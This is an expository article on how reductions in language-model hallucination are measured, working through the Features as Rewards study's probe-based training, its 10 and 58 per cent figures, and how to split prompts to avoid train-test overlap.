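# Measuring whether hallucination reduction generalises beyond the prompts used in training

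## What is measured when a model is said to hallucinate less?

A hallucination is a claim in a language model's answer that a fact-check finds to be false or unsupported, such as an invented citation, a wrong date or a businessman who never existed. Language models write these claims as fluently as correct ones, so a reader who does not already know the subject has little chance of telling them apart. Developers train models to hallucinate less and then publish the percentage reduction. That figure depends on a finite list of prompts, a rule for counting and a fact-checker. Users will type prompts that are not on the list, and whether the improvement holds for those has to be tested. Testing this requires first establishing what the figure counts.

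### One answer, claim by claim

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to hallucinate less, and they reproduce some claims from its answers. According to one of them, the tax case *Eisner v. Macomber* involved Sigmund Eisner, a wealthy businessman with stock in Macomber Industries. The case is real, a foundational US Supreme Court decision on whether a stock dividend is taxable income. The names of the businessman and the company are fabrications. Put that claim into a short answer, with the other three rows made up for illustration, and a fact-check might come out like this:

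| Claim in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The US Supreme Court decided *Eisner v. Macomber* | Supported |
| The dispute was over whether a stock dividend is taxable income | Supported |
| Sigmund Eisner, a businessman, held stock in Macomber Industries | Not supported |
| Macomber first talked about suing over dinner with a friend | Undecidable |

Each row is a claim, or one checkable statement. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call it an entity in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* because they look mainly for names, dates, citations and similar short spans. The answer above has four claims and one hallucination, but splitting the third row into separate claims about the man and the company would give five claims and two hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues give their fact-checker a simple example of this in its instructions. In a sentence that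 wrongly calls Clifford "a small, red dog", the word "red" alone is supported but the whole phrase is not. Counts from two models are comparable only if the same procedure was used to split both sets of answers into claims.

The fact-checker in these studies, called the judge, is a separate language model, usually with web search, that extracts the claims from an answer and checks them. Prasad and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one pass, it lists every checkable claim, with instructions to include too many rather than too few. In another, it searches the web for each claim and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The judge makes mistakes, so its labels only estimate whether claims are true. Real answers are far longer than the example. The answers that Prasad and colleagues collected from Gemma before training it averaged about 65 claims, of which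 the judge labelled 42 "supported", 15 "not supported" and 8 "insufficient information".

The base model is Gemma before that training, and the trained model, which papers on reinforcement learning call the policy, is Gemma after it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts towards the outputs that score well. This takes an enormous number of scores, and getting them from a judge that searches the web is expensive. Prasad and colleagues therefore used probes, which cost roughly a ninetieth as much per item scored.

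A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. The probes that matter most here estimate whether a claim is hallucinated. In the simplest version, which Obeso and colleagues use, the probe takes the activations $h$ at one layer of the network for one token (a word or piece of a word), forms a weighted sum and squeezes the result into a probability:

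$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high on claims the judge marked as hallucinated and low on the rest. The evidence that this works is empirical. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues) also reports that activations are highly predictive of factuality in long answers. But a probe is trained on the judge's labels and reproduces them imperfectly, so when someone reports fewer hallucinations, it matters a good deal whether a judge or a probe counted them.

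### Where claim-by-claim checking comes from

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure the form that later work adopted, building on older research into summarisation and fact verification. They argued that a verdict on a whole answer, or even on a sentence, is too coarse, because 40 per cent of the sentences ChatGPT wrote for them mixed supported and unsupported information. They broke each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked every one against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over all the prompts it answered.

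Min and colleagues asked each system for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check them, at a cost of about four dollars an answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5. Those systems are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) also extracts atomic facts and then validates them.

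FActScore leaves out any prompt that the model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing the hard ones. ChatGPT declined 14 per cent of the prompts. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision, not how much information a model provides. FActScore also gives every atomic fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

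### Three quantities

Suppose a base model answers two prompts. It hallucinates 5 of the 10 claims in one answer and 9 of the 90 claims in the other.

Hallucinations per answer is the total number of hallucinations divided by the number of answers: 14 over 2, or 7.

If a model produces 5 hallucinations in an answer with 10 claims and 9 in an answer with 90, pooling the claims gives 14 hallucinations per 100 claims, or 14 per cent. FActScore's way of averaging takes the share within each answer first, so it averages 50 per cent and 10 per cent to get 30 per cent. Both methods are legitimate, but a paper has to state which one it uses, because pooling gives long answers more weight and averaging the shares does not.

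Relative reduction is one minus the trained model's hallucination count or rate divided by the base model's. If the trained model answers the same two prompts with 4 and 6 hallucinations, it averages 5 per answer. The base model averaged 7, so the relative reduction is $1 - 5/7$, or about 29 per cent.

This may not be progress. If the trained model's two answers contain only 70 claims instead of 100, its rate per claim is 10 over 70, or slightly over 14 per cent. That is the same as the base model's rate, so the model has only learned to write less. Refusals are the extreme case, since an answer without claims contains no hallucinations. A reduction in hallucinations per answer therefore means little unless the number of claims is also reported.

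Prasad and colleagues do report that number. The table below averages their three runs over the test prompts, with the model answering on its own and no corrections added to its text. The rates per claim come from dividing the published averages.

| | Base model | Trained model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 | 10.0% |
| Claims per answer | 63.6 | 63.4 | |
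| Hallucinations per claim | 27.6% | 24.9% | 9.8% |

The answers kept their length, in claims at least, so the two relative reductions nearly agree and brevity does not explain the improvement.

The last row also shows the difference between relative and absolute reductions, which press summaries tend to lose. Hallucinations per claim fell from 27.6 to 24.9 per cent, a relative reduction of about 10 per cent but a fall of only 2.7 percentage points. The headline figure of 58 per cent in *Features as Rewards* is a relative reduction, for the trained model together with a system that catches and corrects claims as it writes. A relative reduction also doesn't show the starting rate. Cutting a rate of 25 per cent by 58 per cent brings it down to 10.5, or 14.5 fewer false claims in every hundred, while the same cut to a rate of 5 per cent brings it down to 2.1, or about 3 fewer.

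The hallucination rate also depends on how undecidable claims are counted. Obeso and colleagues count them as hallucinations, while Prasad and colleagues count only the claims marked "not supported". For the base-model answers that Prasad and colleagues collected, the narrow rule gives a rate of 23 per cent and the broad rule gives 35 per cent, using the same verdicts. The choice of rule can create or erase a reduction. If training turned an answer with 15 unsupported and 8 undecidable claims into one with 10 and 13, perhaps because the model now prefers details too obscure to look up, the narrow rule would give a reduction of a third and the broad rule would give none.

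### The population behind the test prompts

Nobody cares about a few hundred test prompts for their own sake. They are a sample, and the quantity of interest is the average reduction over the whole population of prompts from which they came. Write $h_B(x)$ for the number of hallucinations to expect when the base model answers prompt $x$, and $h_T(x)$ for the trained model. The target is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_T(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[h_B(x)]}$$

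where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. The estimate replaces each average with the average over the test prompts.

This is a ratio of averages, not an average of the reductions on single prompts, which can vary widely. If one prompt goes from 20 hallucinations to 10 and another from 2 to 3, the ratio of averages gives a reduction of 41 per cent, but the reductions on the single prompts are 50 per cent and minus 50 per cent, which average to zero. The reduction on a single prompt is undefined if the base model made no mistakes on it.

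$R$ is defined for a population of prompts and changes with that population. For example, ChatGPT's FActScore dropped from 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the most obscure. Most work on long answers draws its prompts from LongFact or LongFact++. LongFact is a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Obeso and colleagues built LongFact++ because they found that LongFact's prompts often drew vague and generic answers.

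LongFact++ is about ten times as large. A language model wrote most of it, with 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, such as the molecular mechanisms of viral DNA replication in herpesviruses. Obeso and colleagues added 500 biography prompts from Min and colleagues, about 1,000 prompts that ask for references throughout the text, and 500 on landmark US court cases. Prompts about less famous cases mostly drew refusals. The set contains no reference answers, so every study that uses it needs a judge.

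Both groups add a sentence to each prompt requesting "as many specific details and examples as possible", so that the model will give details it may get wrong. These prompts are not typical of what people ask, so a reduction in hallucination measured on them may not match the reduction in ordinary use.

The test sample can also be narrower than the dataset's name suggests. The developer's announcement, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, describes LongFact++ as spanning eight domains, but all 999 held-out prompts come from four of them: biography, medicine, citations and law. The held-out result is therefore an estimate for those four domains only. The base model averaged 17.5 hallucinations per answer on those prompts and 14.8 on the broader mix set aside for training and validation, most likely because the subjects differ.

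### Four things "generalises" can mean

A claim that a reduction generalises is incomplete until it names what was new in the test.

New answers to the training prompts are the weakest test of generalisation. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. New answers can show that the trained model hallucinates less on those prompts and that the original result was not due to chance. This random variation is small over hundreds of prompts. Three runs of the base model on the same test set gave 17.46, 17.62 and 17.52 hallucinations per answer.

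A held-out test set normally shows whether a reduction in hallucination extends to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. If the reduction on the held-out prompts matches the reduction on the training prompts, the model hallucinates less on LongFact++-like prompts in general, and has not merely learned the right answers or evasions for the questions it was trained on.

Fewer hallucinations on new subjects or forms of question support the claim that training changed something broader than the model's habits with one type of prompt. Researchers might train a model on biographies and test it on medicine, or train it on long essays and test it on trivia. Success on new prompts of the training type does not guarantee success on other types, and the result can depend on which type was used for training. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers did nearly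 as well on short trivia answers as probes trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is about detecting hallucinations and may not hold for reducing them.

Researchers can also keep the prompts and answers the same and have a different fact-checker grade the answers. If the reduction remains, it supports a different conclusion, that the trained model makes fewer false claims and not just fewer of the type that one particular judge flags. Obeso and colleagues ran this sort of check on their probes, using a second model to relabel 224 answers.

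Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. Prasad and colleagues graded their held-out answers with the same judge and instructions that produced the labels for their probes. Their 10 per cent figure is therefore evidence about new prompts, but not about how a different judge would have graded the answers.

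## How did one study measure a 58 per cent reduction on held-out prompts?

The headline 58 per cent reduction in *Features as Rewards* comes from the same model and test prompts as the 10 per cent figure, but with probes running alongside the model. The probes flag suspect claims in the answer, and the model corrects or withdraws them. Both corrections and withdrawals count as successes in the final figure.

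### Labelled claims and labelled corrections

Prasad and colleagues first had Gemma, as Google released it, answer 21,064 LongFact++ prompts four times each. They lost about 9 per cent of the answers to failed calls to Gemini. Gemini checked every claim in the remaining 76,849 answers twice, in batches of ten. It labelled a claim "supported" only if the claim was true and the answer used it correctly in context. Claims with two different verdicts were labelled "insufficient information". This produced about five million labelled claims, 1.14 million of them "not supported".

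A probe trained on those labels can learn to spot a hallucination but not to recognise a good correction. Prasad and colleagues therefore prompted Gemma again with each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims, telling it that a student had written the text and a grader had flagged the claim. Gemma had to choose whether to maintain the claim, correct it with the right fact or retract it for lack of knowledge, and then write a short continuation that did so. The paper calls this continuation an intervention.

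Untrained Gemma was poor at the task. It tried to correct 48 per cent of the claims, maintained 39 per cent and retracted 13 per cent. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again using web search. Only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, while 73 per cent missed it, for example by correcting the wrong part of the claim. Of the retractions, 69 per cent withdrew the right thing. The higher rate is unsurprising, because a model can retract a claim it doubts without knowing the correct fact.

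Retractions can still be wrong. When the probes flagged the claim about Sigmund Eisner and Macomber Industries, the trained model said it was not familiar with a tax case called *Eisner v. Macomber*. Gemini marked this retraction as incorrect because the case is real.

### Four probes

Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to these labels, all of them on the activations of untrained Gemma.

| Probe | What it estimates |
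|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported |
| Correction | Which of five grades Gemini would give a correction, from "fixed" to "incorrect maintain" |
| Retraction | Which of three grades Gemini would give a retraction |

These probes are more elaborate than the weighted sum in Obeso and colleagues' simplest probe. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, the same kind of network as a language model. The other three use attention, so they learn which tokens in a passage to weigh most heavily before they produce a score. All four are tiny compared with Gemma, and they reuse activations that Gemma already computes when it processes the text. On validation prompts, the classification probe scored 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5.

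### Rewarding the repairs

Each step of the reinforcement learning used 32 training prompts with 16 answers to each, or 512 answers. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processed the answers, and the localisation and classification probes read its activations to find claims with a score of at least 0.7. The pipeline kept 1,024 flagged claims, and the model in training wrote 32 interventions for each one. Each of the 360 training steps therefore had 32,768 interventions to score. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 steps. Computing the rewards with probes cost $3,818.

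A correction earned its correction-probe score, up to 0.95. A retraction earned its retraction-probe score reduced by about a third, because retracting is easier and Prasad and colleagues preferred corrections. They also set a target of 60 corrections to 40 retractions and reduced the reward for retractions whenever the model produced too many. Maintaining a flagged claim earned nothing. Illegible or badly formatted text lost 0.2. The original Gemma also checked each intervention for vagueness, and vague ones earned nothing. Each intervention was ultimately judged by whether it scored above the average for its claim.

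The model was rewarded only for its interventions. The preceding answer was treated as context, so the model was never rewarded for getting a fact right in the first place. The 10 per cent reduction in hallucinations in its ordinary answers is a side effect of learning to repair them.

The results at different stages of training fit this account. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted 50 per cent of correctly flagged claims, up from 13 per cent, but its ordinary answers still averaged 17.5 hallucinations. That average had fallen by 6 per cent after 180 steps and by 10 per cent after 360. Prasad and colleagues do not claim to know how the skill of retracting hallucinations carried over to avoiding them.

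### The prompts

LongFact++ came already divided into training and test prompts. Prasad and colleagues set aside about 5 per cent of the training prompts for validation, which gave them this split:

| Subject | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 3,770 | 179 | 250 |
| Science | 5,143 | 257 | 0 |
| Medicine | 2,150 | 100 | 249 |
| History | 1,603 | 96 | 0 |
| Geography | 1,141 | 59 | 0 |
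| Citations | 1,014 | 69 | 250 |
| Law | 926 | 52 | 250 |
| Other | 4,293 | 212 | 0 |
| Total | 20,040 | 1,024 | 999 |

The probes and the model both learned from the 20,040 training prompts, and neither learned from the test prompts.

The even spread over four subjects matches the way Obeso and colleagues built their own LongFact++ test set, which they drew equally from the same four to balance the coverage. It makes the test quite different from the training mix. Citations and law supply half of the test prompts but less than a tenth of the training prompts, and science, the largest subject in training, is missing from the test. (The sizes of the categories do not match the description that Obeso and colleagues published, because Prasad and colleagues worked from an earlier version of the dataset.)

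The held-out prompts may be similar to the training prompts. Obeso and colleagues generated the biography questions from one fixed template and the legal questions from a set of templates that ask for the factual background of a case. A legal test prompt may therefore differ from a training prompt only in the case name.

### The test

For each test prompt, the trained model writes an answer and the probes scan it from the beginning. At the first claim that scores 0.7 or more, the model writes 32 candidate interventions. The system chooses the action that most candidates take, then keeps the candidate with the highest probe score among those taking that action. It inserts this text after the claim, usually with an opening such as "actually, let me check that", and the model continues from there. The scan then resumes on the new text, and an answer can receive up to 30 interventions.

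Gemini then checks the finished answer as before, compares the hallucinations it finds with the claims the probes flagged, and grades every intervention. Prasad and colleagues say they did not tune the 0.7 threshold for this evaluation.

Calls to Gemini sometimes fail, so they averaged only over prompts for which every stage worked. This is sensible, but their results table doesn't show how many of the 999 prompts remained. If failures were more common on long or difficult answers, the averages would describe a slightly easier set of prompts than the original set.

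### Working out the 58 per cent

The overall reduction compares the errors that remain in the whole system's answers with the errors in the original model's answers:

$$\text{overall reduction} = 1 - \frac{G + FP\,(1 - S) - C\,(F + CR)}{G_{\text{base}}}$$

The numerator is the number of hallucinations in the text, plus the true claims that the system corrected or withdrew by mistake, minus the hallucinations that it caught and dealt with. Prasad and colleagues ran the evaluation with three random seeds, the numbers that set a computer's random choices. The counts in the table are averages per answer.

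| Symbol | Meaning | Seed 42 | Seed 84 | Seed 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | Hallucinations in the text | 9.44 | 9.41 | 9.86 |
| $FP$ | Claims that the probes flagged wrongly | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| $S$ | Share of wrongly flagged claims that the model left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $C$ | Hallucinations that the probes caught | 5.23 | 5.24 | 5.62 |
| $F$ | Share fixed | 0.2133 | 0.2335 | 0.2100 |
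| $CR$ | Share properly retracted | 0.3765 | 0.3515 | 0.3520 |
| $G_{\text{base}}$ | Hallucinations in the base model's text | 17.46 | 17.62 | 17.52 |
| | Overall reduction | 58.0% | 59.3% | 56.6% |

For seed 42, the system fixed or retracted 0.2133 + 0.3765 = 0.5898 of the 5.23 hallucinations it caught, or 3.08 per answer. The calculation is then

$$1 - \frac{9.44 + 0.97 - 3.08}{17.46} = 1 - \frac{7.33}{17.46} = 58.0\%$$

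and the three seeds average 58.0 per cent as well.

The zeros for $S$ are a drawback of the training. With the same probes, untrained Gemma left 29 to 44 per cent of the wrongly flagged claims unchanged. The trained model corrected or retracted all of them, presumably because training never rewarded it for maintaining a claim. Every false alarm therefore damages a true claim, which the formula rightly counts against the system.

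### Three sources of improvement

Prasad and colleagues also ran the trained model with the probes flagging claims but without inserting anything into its answers. Those answers are simply what the model writes by itself. With seed 42 they contained 15.65 hallucinations on average, which makes it possible to split the 58 per cent into parts. Each part is a difference divided by the base model's 17.46:

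- The trained model's own answers have fewer hallucinations: (17.46 − 15.65) / 17.46 = 10.4 per cent.
- With interventions inserted into the running text, the model writes fewer still: (15.65 − 9.44) / 17.46 = 35.6 per cent.
- Interventions fix or retract more hallucinations than the number of true claims they damage: (3.08 − 0.97) / 17.46 = 12.1 per cent.

The three parts of the reduction, averaged over the three seeds and rounded, are 10, 35 and 13 per cent. Anyone who runs the trained model as an ordinary chatbot, with no probes and no inserted text, should expect only the 10 per cent reduction on prompts like these. The abstract of *Features as Rewards* makes clear that the 58 per cent reduction depends on running the model with its probes. The paper's list of contributions omits this condition and describes "a policy that is 58% less likely to hallucinate", which is not true of the policy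 alone.

The training that produced the 10 per cent figure does not seem to have weakened the model's other abilities much. On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within about a point of the original, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it fell from 69.2 to 67.2. When Gemini compared the two models' answers to the 999 test prompts, it rated the trained model's answer better 508 times, or about half the time.

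The 35 per cent, called the in-context reduction, is harder to interpret. A language model generates each word based on the text so far, including any corrections in it. In their announcement, Prasad and colleagues suggest that correcting an early error prevents later claims from building on it, and that the presence of corrections may also make the model more accurate in general. Some of the reduction occurs because answers with insertions contain about 7 per cent fewer claims than the base model's.

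Insertions can also derail an answer. One test prompt asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model first made a correction that Gemini accepted, but later it wrongly retracted its claim that the case existed. It spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of derailment in about 3 per cent of answers. They expect that a more capable base model trained on inserted interventions would solve the problem, but they have not tested this.

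### How much did the training contribute?

Much of the in-context reduction does not require a trained model. Prasad and colleagues evaluated several combinations of the same probes and insertions with untrained Gemma, and these also worked. The percentages in the table come from applying their formulas to their published averages, except those for the fine-tuned model, which they report directly. The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

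| System | Model's own answers | In-context | Fixed or retracted, net | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma, interventions inserted | 0% | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, interventions inserted | −1% | 33% | 8% | 39% |
| Trained Gemma, interventions not inserted | 10% | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, inserted, one candidate each | 10% | 35% | 12% | 57% |
| Trained Gemma, inserted, best of 32 candidates | 10% | 35% | 13% | 58% |

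Without any reinforcement learning, Gemma with probes and insertions achieves a 31 per cent reduction, more than half of the headline 58 per cent. Training added the other 27 points. The announcement gives untrained Gemma's in-context reduction as 24.9 per cent, while the averages in the paper's appendix give 25.9. Writing 32 candidates and keeping the best adds less than two points over writing one, so most of the benefit does not depend on that extra computation.

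The system without insertions saves the interventions separately and leaves the answer unchanged. The 21 per cent in that row refers to hallucinations that a reader would see corrected only if the system displayed the interventions alongside the answer.

The fine-tuned model, which was trained to imitate examples directly, without rewards, is a useful comparison for the 10 per cent. Prasad and colleagues added this experiment at readers' request, using the corrections and retractions they had collected for the probes. The fine-tuned model handled flagged claims better than untrained Gemma, but its own answers did not improve. The paper prints the change as −0.01 per cent, but its other figures add up only if the change was about −1.3 per cent, so the printed figure is probably a fraction with a percentage sign added. Either way, training on examples of good repairs did not make the model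 hallucinate less in the first place, whereas rewarding good repairs apparently did. The comparison uses only one seed of the fine-tuned model, and a different fine-tuning recipe might have done better.

### Retractions count as successes

The system fixes or properly retracts 58 per cent of the hallucinations that its probes catch. On average, it fixes 22 per cent and retracts 36 per cent. The other 42 per cent stay wrong, as do all the hallucinations that the probes miss, which are nearly half of the total.

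A retraction leaves the false claim in the answer. One of Gemma's answers included the claim that the European Commission had blocked a bid by Siemens for Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked the merger in 2019. The model's intervention was a statement that it was not aware of such a blocked acquisition in 2005, with advice to check the source. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction. The warning about the false date is of some use to the reader, but it doesn't give the right date and may leave the reader doubting that the Commission blocked the merger at all.

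A "fixed" grade does not always mean that the right fact has replaced the wrong one. In a medical answer, Gemma gave a fabricated example of severe bleeding, a traffic collision at Exit 27 of the I-95 motorway on a date in January 2024. Its intervention replaced the collision with the true but general statement that severe blood loss or dehydration can cause a dangerous drop in blood volume. Gemini graded this as a fix, although the answer no longer included the specific example that the prompt required.

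The measured reduction depends on how the formula treats retractions. If only fixes count as successes, the overall reduction drops from 58 to 47 per cent. The part due to repairs almost vanishes, because the system fixes about 1.2 hallucinations per answer but damages 0.9 true claims. If the formula counts every false claim the model writes, whatever it later says about them, the reduction is 45 per cent.

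The best figure depends on how someone uses the answers. For a reader who takes in every correction and retraction, 58 per cent is a fair summary, but 45 per cent is better for someone who copies a paragraph without the retraction that follows it. This choice changes the headline reduction by 13 percentage points, far more than the choice of seed does. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, has put selected answers online with the flagged claims and interventions marked, so readers can see examples of the different grades. Because the answers were selected, readers cannot use them to confirm the averages.

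The three seeds give reductions between 56.6 and 59.3 per cent, but they all use the same 999 test prompts. The paper reports results for each seed and gives no confidence interval over prompts, so the narrow range does not show how much the 58 per cent figure would have changed on a different 999 prompts.

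## How should prompts be divided between training the model, training the probe and testing?

A test result applies to new prompts only if the test prompts are new. A question worded differently from every training prompt may still not be new, because it can ask about a person or court case that came up in training. The probe learns from prompts too, so researchers have to keep the test prompts out of both training sets. The safest approach is to divide the prompts once, by a fixed procedure, before training the model or the probe.

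### From one pool to five sets

The procedure starts with a single pool of prompts from the population that the final claim will describe. If researchers write the training prompts first and collect test prompts later, the two sets may differ in ways that nobody can trace. Next, researchers should remove any wording that every prompt shares, such as the request for specific details in the LongFact++ studies, because it makes all the prompts look alike.

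Prompts about the same subject then go into one group, and the whole group later goes into the same set, because questions about one subject draw on the same facts. If reinforcement learning has stopped a model from inventing a birthplace for Ada Lovelace, the model will probably do better on any other question about her life. That improvement is real, but it is poor evidence that the model will hallucinate less about people who never came up in training.

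This matters for LongFact++, most of which consists of 20 questions on each of 1,000 topics. If two thirds of the prompts were assigned to model training at random, ignoring topic, then on average about 13 of the 19 other questions on a test question's topic would be in the model-training set, and hardly any test question would be on a new topic.

A language model can do most of the grouping by naming the main subject of each prompt. Matching the names to encyclopedia titles then groups alternative spellings together. A prompt about both Lovelace and Charles Babbage joins their two groups into one. A prompt about British mathematicians in general would join dozens of groups, so it is easier to drop it.

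Near-duplicates need a separate search, because the grouping will miss some subjects. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies of a question can leave paraphrases of it behind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed how the developers of leading models say they keep benchmark questions out of their training data. Every method they named compares words, usually by looking for a shared run of words, with no consensus on its length, which ranged from 10 to 20 words. The Gemini 2.5 release also mentioned comparing meanings but gave no details.

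The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that checks both wording and meaning. The first stage looks for runs of eight tokens that two texts share, and flags a text if these runs cover more than half of it. The second stage compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings with a cosine similarity close to 1. The filter treats pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 as likely paraphrases, and leaves pairs above 0.95 to the search for exact copies.

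These thresholds need adjusting for short prompts written from a template. For example, the made-up prompt "Write a detailed account of the life and career of Ada Lovelace" shares its first 10 words out of 12 with the same prompt about Alan Turing, so the first stage would flag the pair, although the answers have almost no facts in common. "What did Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine contribute to computing?" shares no run of eight words with either prompt, but it overlaps heavily in subject with the first. For templated prompts, comparing only the parts that vary makes more sense. Reading a hundred or so pairs close to each threshold will show whether it is set correctly.

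It is less clear how much near-duplicates inflate scores. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions and found that two small models answered fewer of them correctly, as expected if they had partly memorised the originals. However, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also often get a paraphrase right after getting the original wrong, which memorisation alone cannot explain. Both papers study questions that may have leaked into a model's original training, which outsiders cannot control. Researchers dividing their own pool of prompts don't need to settle the matter, because they can delete one prompt from each close pair and lose very little data.

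Suppose 12,000 prompts are left, 3,000 in each of four domains. Within each domain, a random draw assigns whole groups to five sets.

| Set | Prompts | From each domain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 8,000 | 2,000 | Producing the answers that update the model |
| Probe training | 2,000 | 500 | Fitting the probe to the judge's labels |
| Probe validation | 500 | 125 | Choosing the probe's layer, settings and threshold |
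| Development | 500 | 125 | Choosing the checkpoint and the settings for model training |
| Held-out | 1,000 | 250 | The final test |

The totals will be slightly off because groups vary in size, but this does no harm. Drawing within each domain gives every set the same mix of subjects, so a gap between the reductions on training and held-out prompts cannot come from a difference in the mix. Keeping an entire domain out of training instead tests whether the reduction carries over to new subjects. A split can also be much smaller than this one. Wong, Engels and Nanda used sets of 1,496, 160 and 373 biography prompts.

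The last step is to freeze the lists before anyone generates an answer, and to publish them with the group labels and the random seed. Other researchers can then look for overlaps that the team missed. Publication also prevents a team that dislikes its test result from secretly dividing the prompts again, which would give it a second chance at a lucky test set.

### Which overlap spoils which claim

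Not every overlap is equally harmful, and some results survive even a careless split.

| Sets that share prompts | Claim that the overlap spoils | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and test | The headline reduction, as a result about new prompts | The reduction on the training prompts themselves |
| Probe training and test | The probe's accuracy, and any result that uses the probe at test time | A judged reduction in the answers the model writes on its own |
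| Probe training and model training | The reward curve, as a forecast for new prompts | A judged reduction on held-out prompts |
| Development and test | The reduction for whichever checkpoint or setting came out best | The reduction for a checkpoint fixed in advance |

If the test includes prompts used to train the model, its result combines the reduction on those prompts with the reduction on new ones. Suppose a model hallucinates 25 per cent less on its training prompts but only 10 per cent less on new ones, and a fifth of the test prompts come from training. If the base model hallucinates about equally often on both kinds of prompt, the measured reduction will be 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10, or 13 per cent. That is higher than the reduction on new prompts, but readers couldn't tell this from the overall figure alone.

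Overlap between the probe-training prompts and the test prompts is easier to overlook, because the model has never trained on the test prompts. But a probe trained on the judge's verdict on Sigmund Eisner may give that name a high score the next time it appears, without having learned any general sign of fabrication. This would inflate the probe's accuracy on the test prompts and any reduction that depends on the probe flagging claims during the test. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by keeping the test prompts out of probe training. If they hadn't, only the reduction in the model's own answers, 10 percentage points of their 58-point reduction, would have been reasonably safe.

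They used the same 20,040 prompts to train the probes and the model, which is the overlap in the third row. When a model answers a labelled prompt again during reinforcement learning, it repeats many of the claims the judge has already checked. The probe scores those claims more accurately than claims about something unfamiliar. The reward curve, which plots the average reward over training, therefore looks better than it would on new prompts. This matters to a developer who wants to label a few thousand prompts and then train on many more without labels, because the curve comes entirely from labelled prompts.

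A judge's verdicts on held-out prompts do not have this problem, because neither the model nor the probe has seen those prompts. The overlap may have affected the rewards and so made the trained model better or worse, but the held-out test still measures that model fairly.

The table leaves out the base model's original training data. The trained model starts from the base model's weights, so earlier exposure to a test prompt affects both models in the comparison.

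### Should the probe and the model share prompts?

The main argument for sharing prompts is that labels are expensive. Prasad and colleagues' estimate of the cost of computing rewards using Gemini with web search works out at about 3.5 cents per graded intervention, and they had millions of claims and interventions to label. The probe's rewards are also most accurate on the labelled prompts, so it seems wasteful to bar the model from training on them. In the 12,000-prompt example, barring them removes a fifth of the 10,000 prompts that could train the model. Prompts can also be scarce, since there are a limited number of landmark court cases to ask about.

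One argument against training the probe and the model on the same prompts is that the study never tests whether the probe can supervise training on prompts without labels, which is the main attraction of a cheap probe. Sharing prompts also passes on more of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks a true claim as unsupported and the probe memorises that verdict, the model's reward will reflect the same mistake whenever the claim comes up. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe can reproduce only mistakes that follow a pattern.

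A separate set for training the probe takes less work to build if the probe needs few labels. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to decide whether an answer to a science question meets a given criterion, such as explaining that fusion converts mass into energy. They trained each probe to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the activations of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives the "yes" and "no" verdicts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On held-out questions, the probe scored 0.834 with 1,000 training questions, 0.828 with 500 and still 0.805 with 100.

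A few hundred prompts would therefore be enough for a probe of this kind, and setting them aside would do little harm to the model's training. Hallucination probes may need more, since they have to work on claims about every person, case and disease in the prompts. Xie and colleagues' labels were also far cheaper, because GPT-4o did not have to search the web to produce them. The 3,766 labels cost $2.43, or less than a tenth of a cent each.

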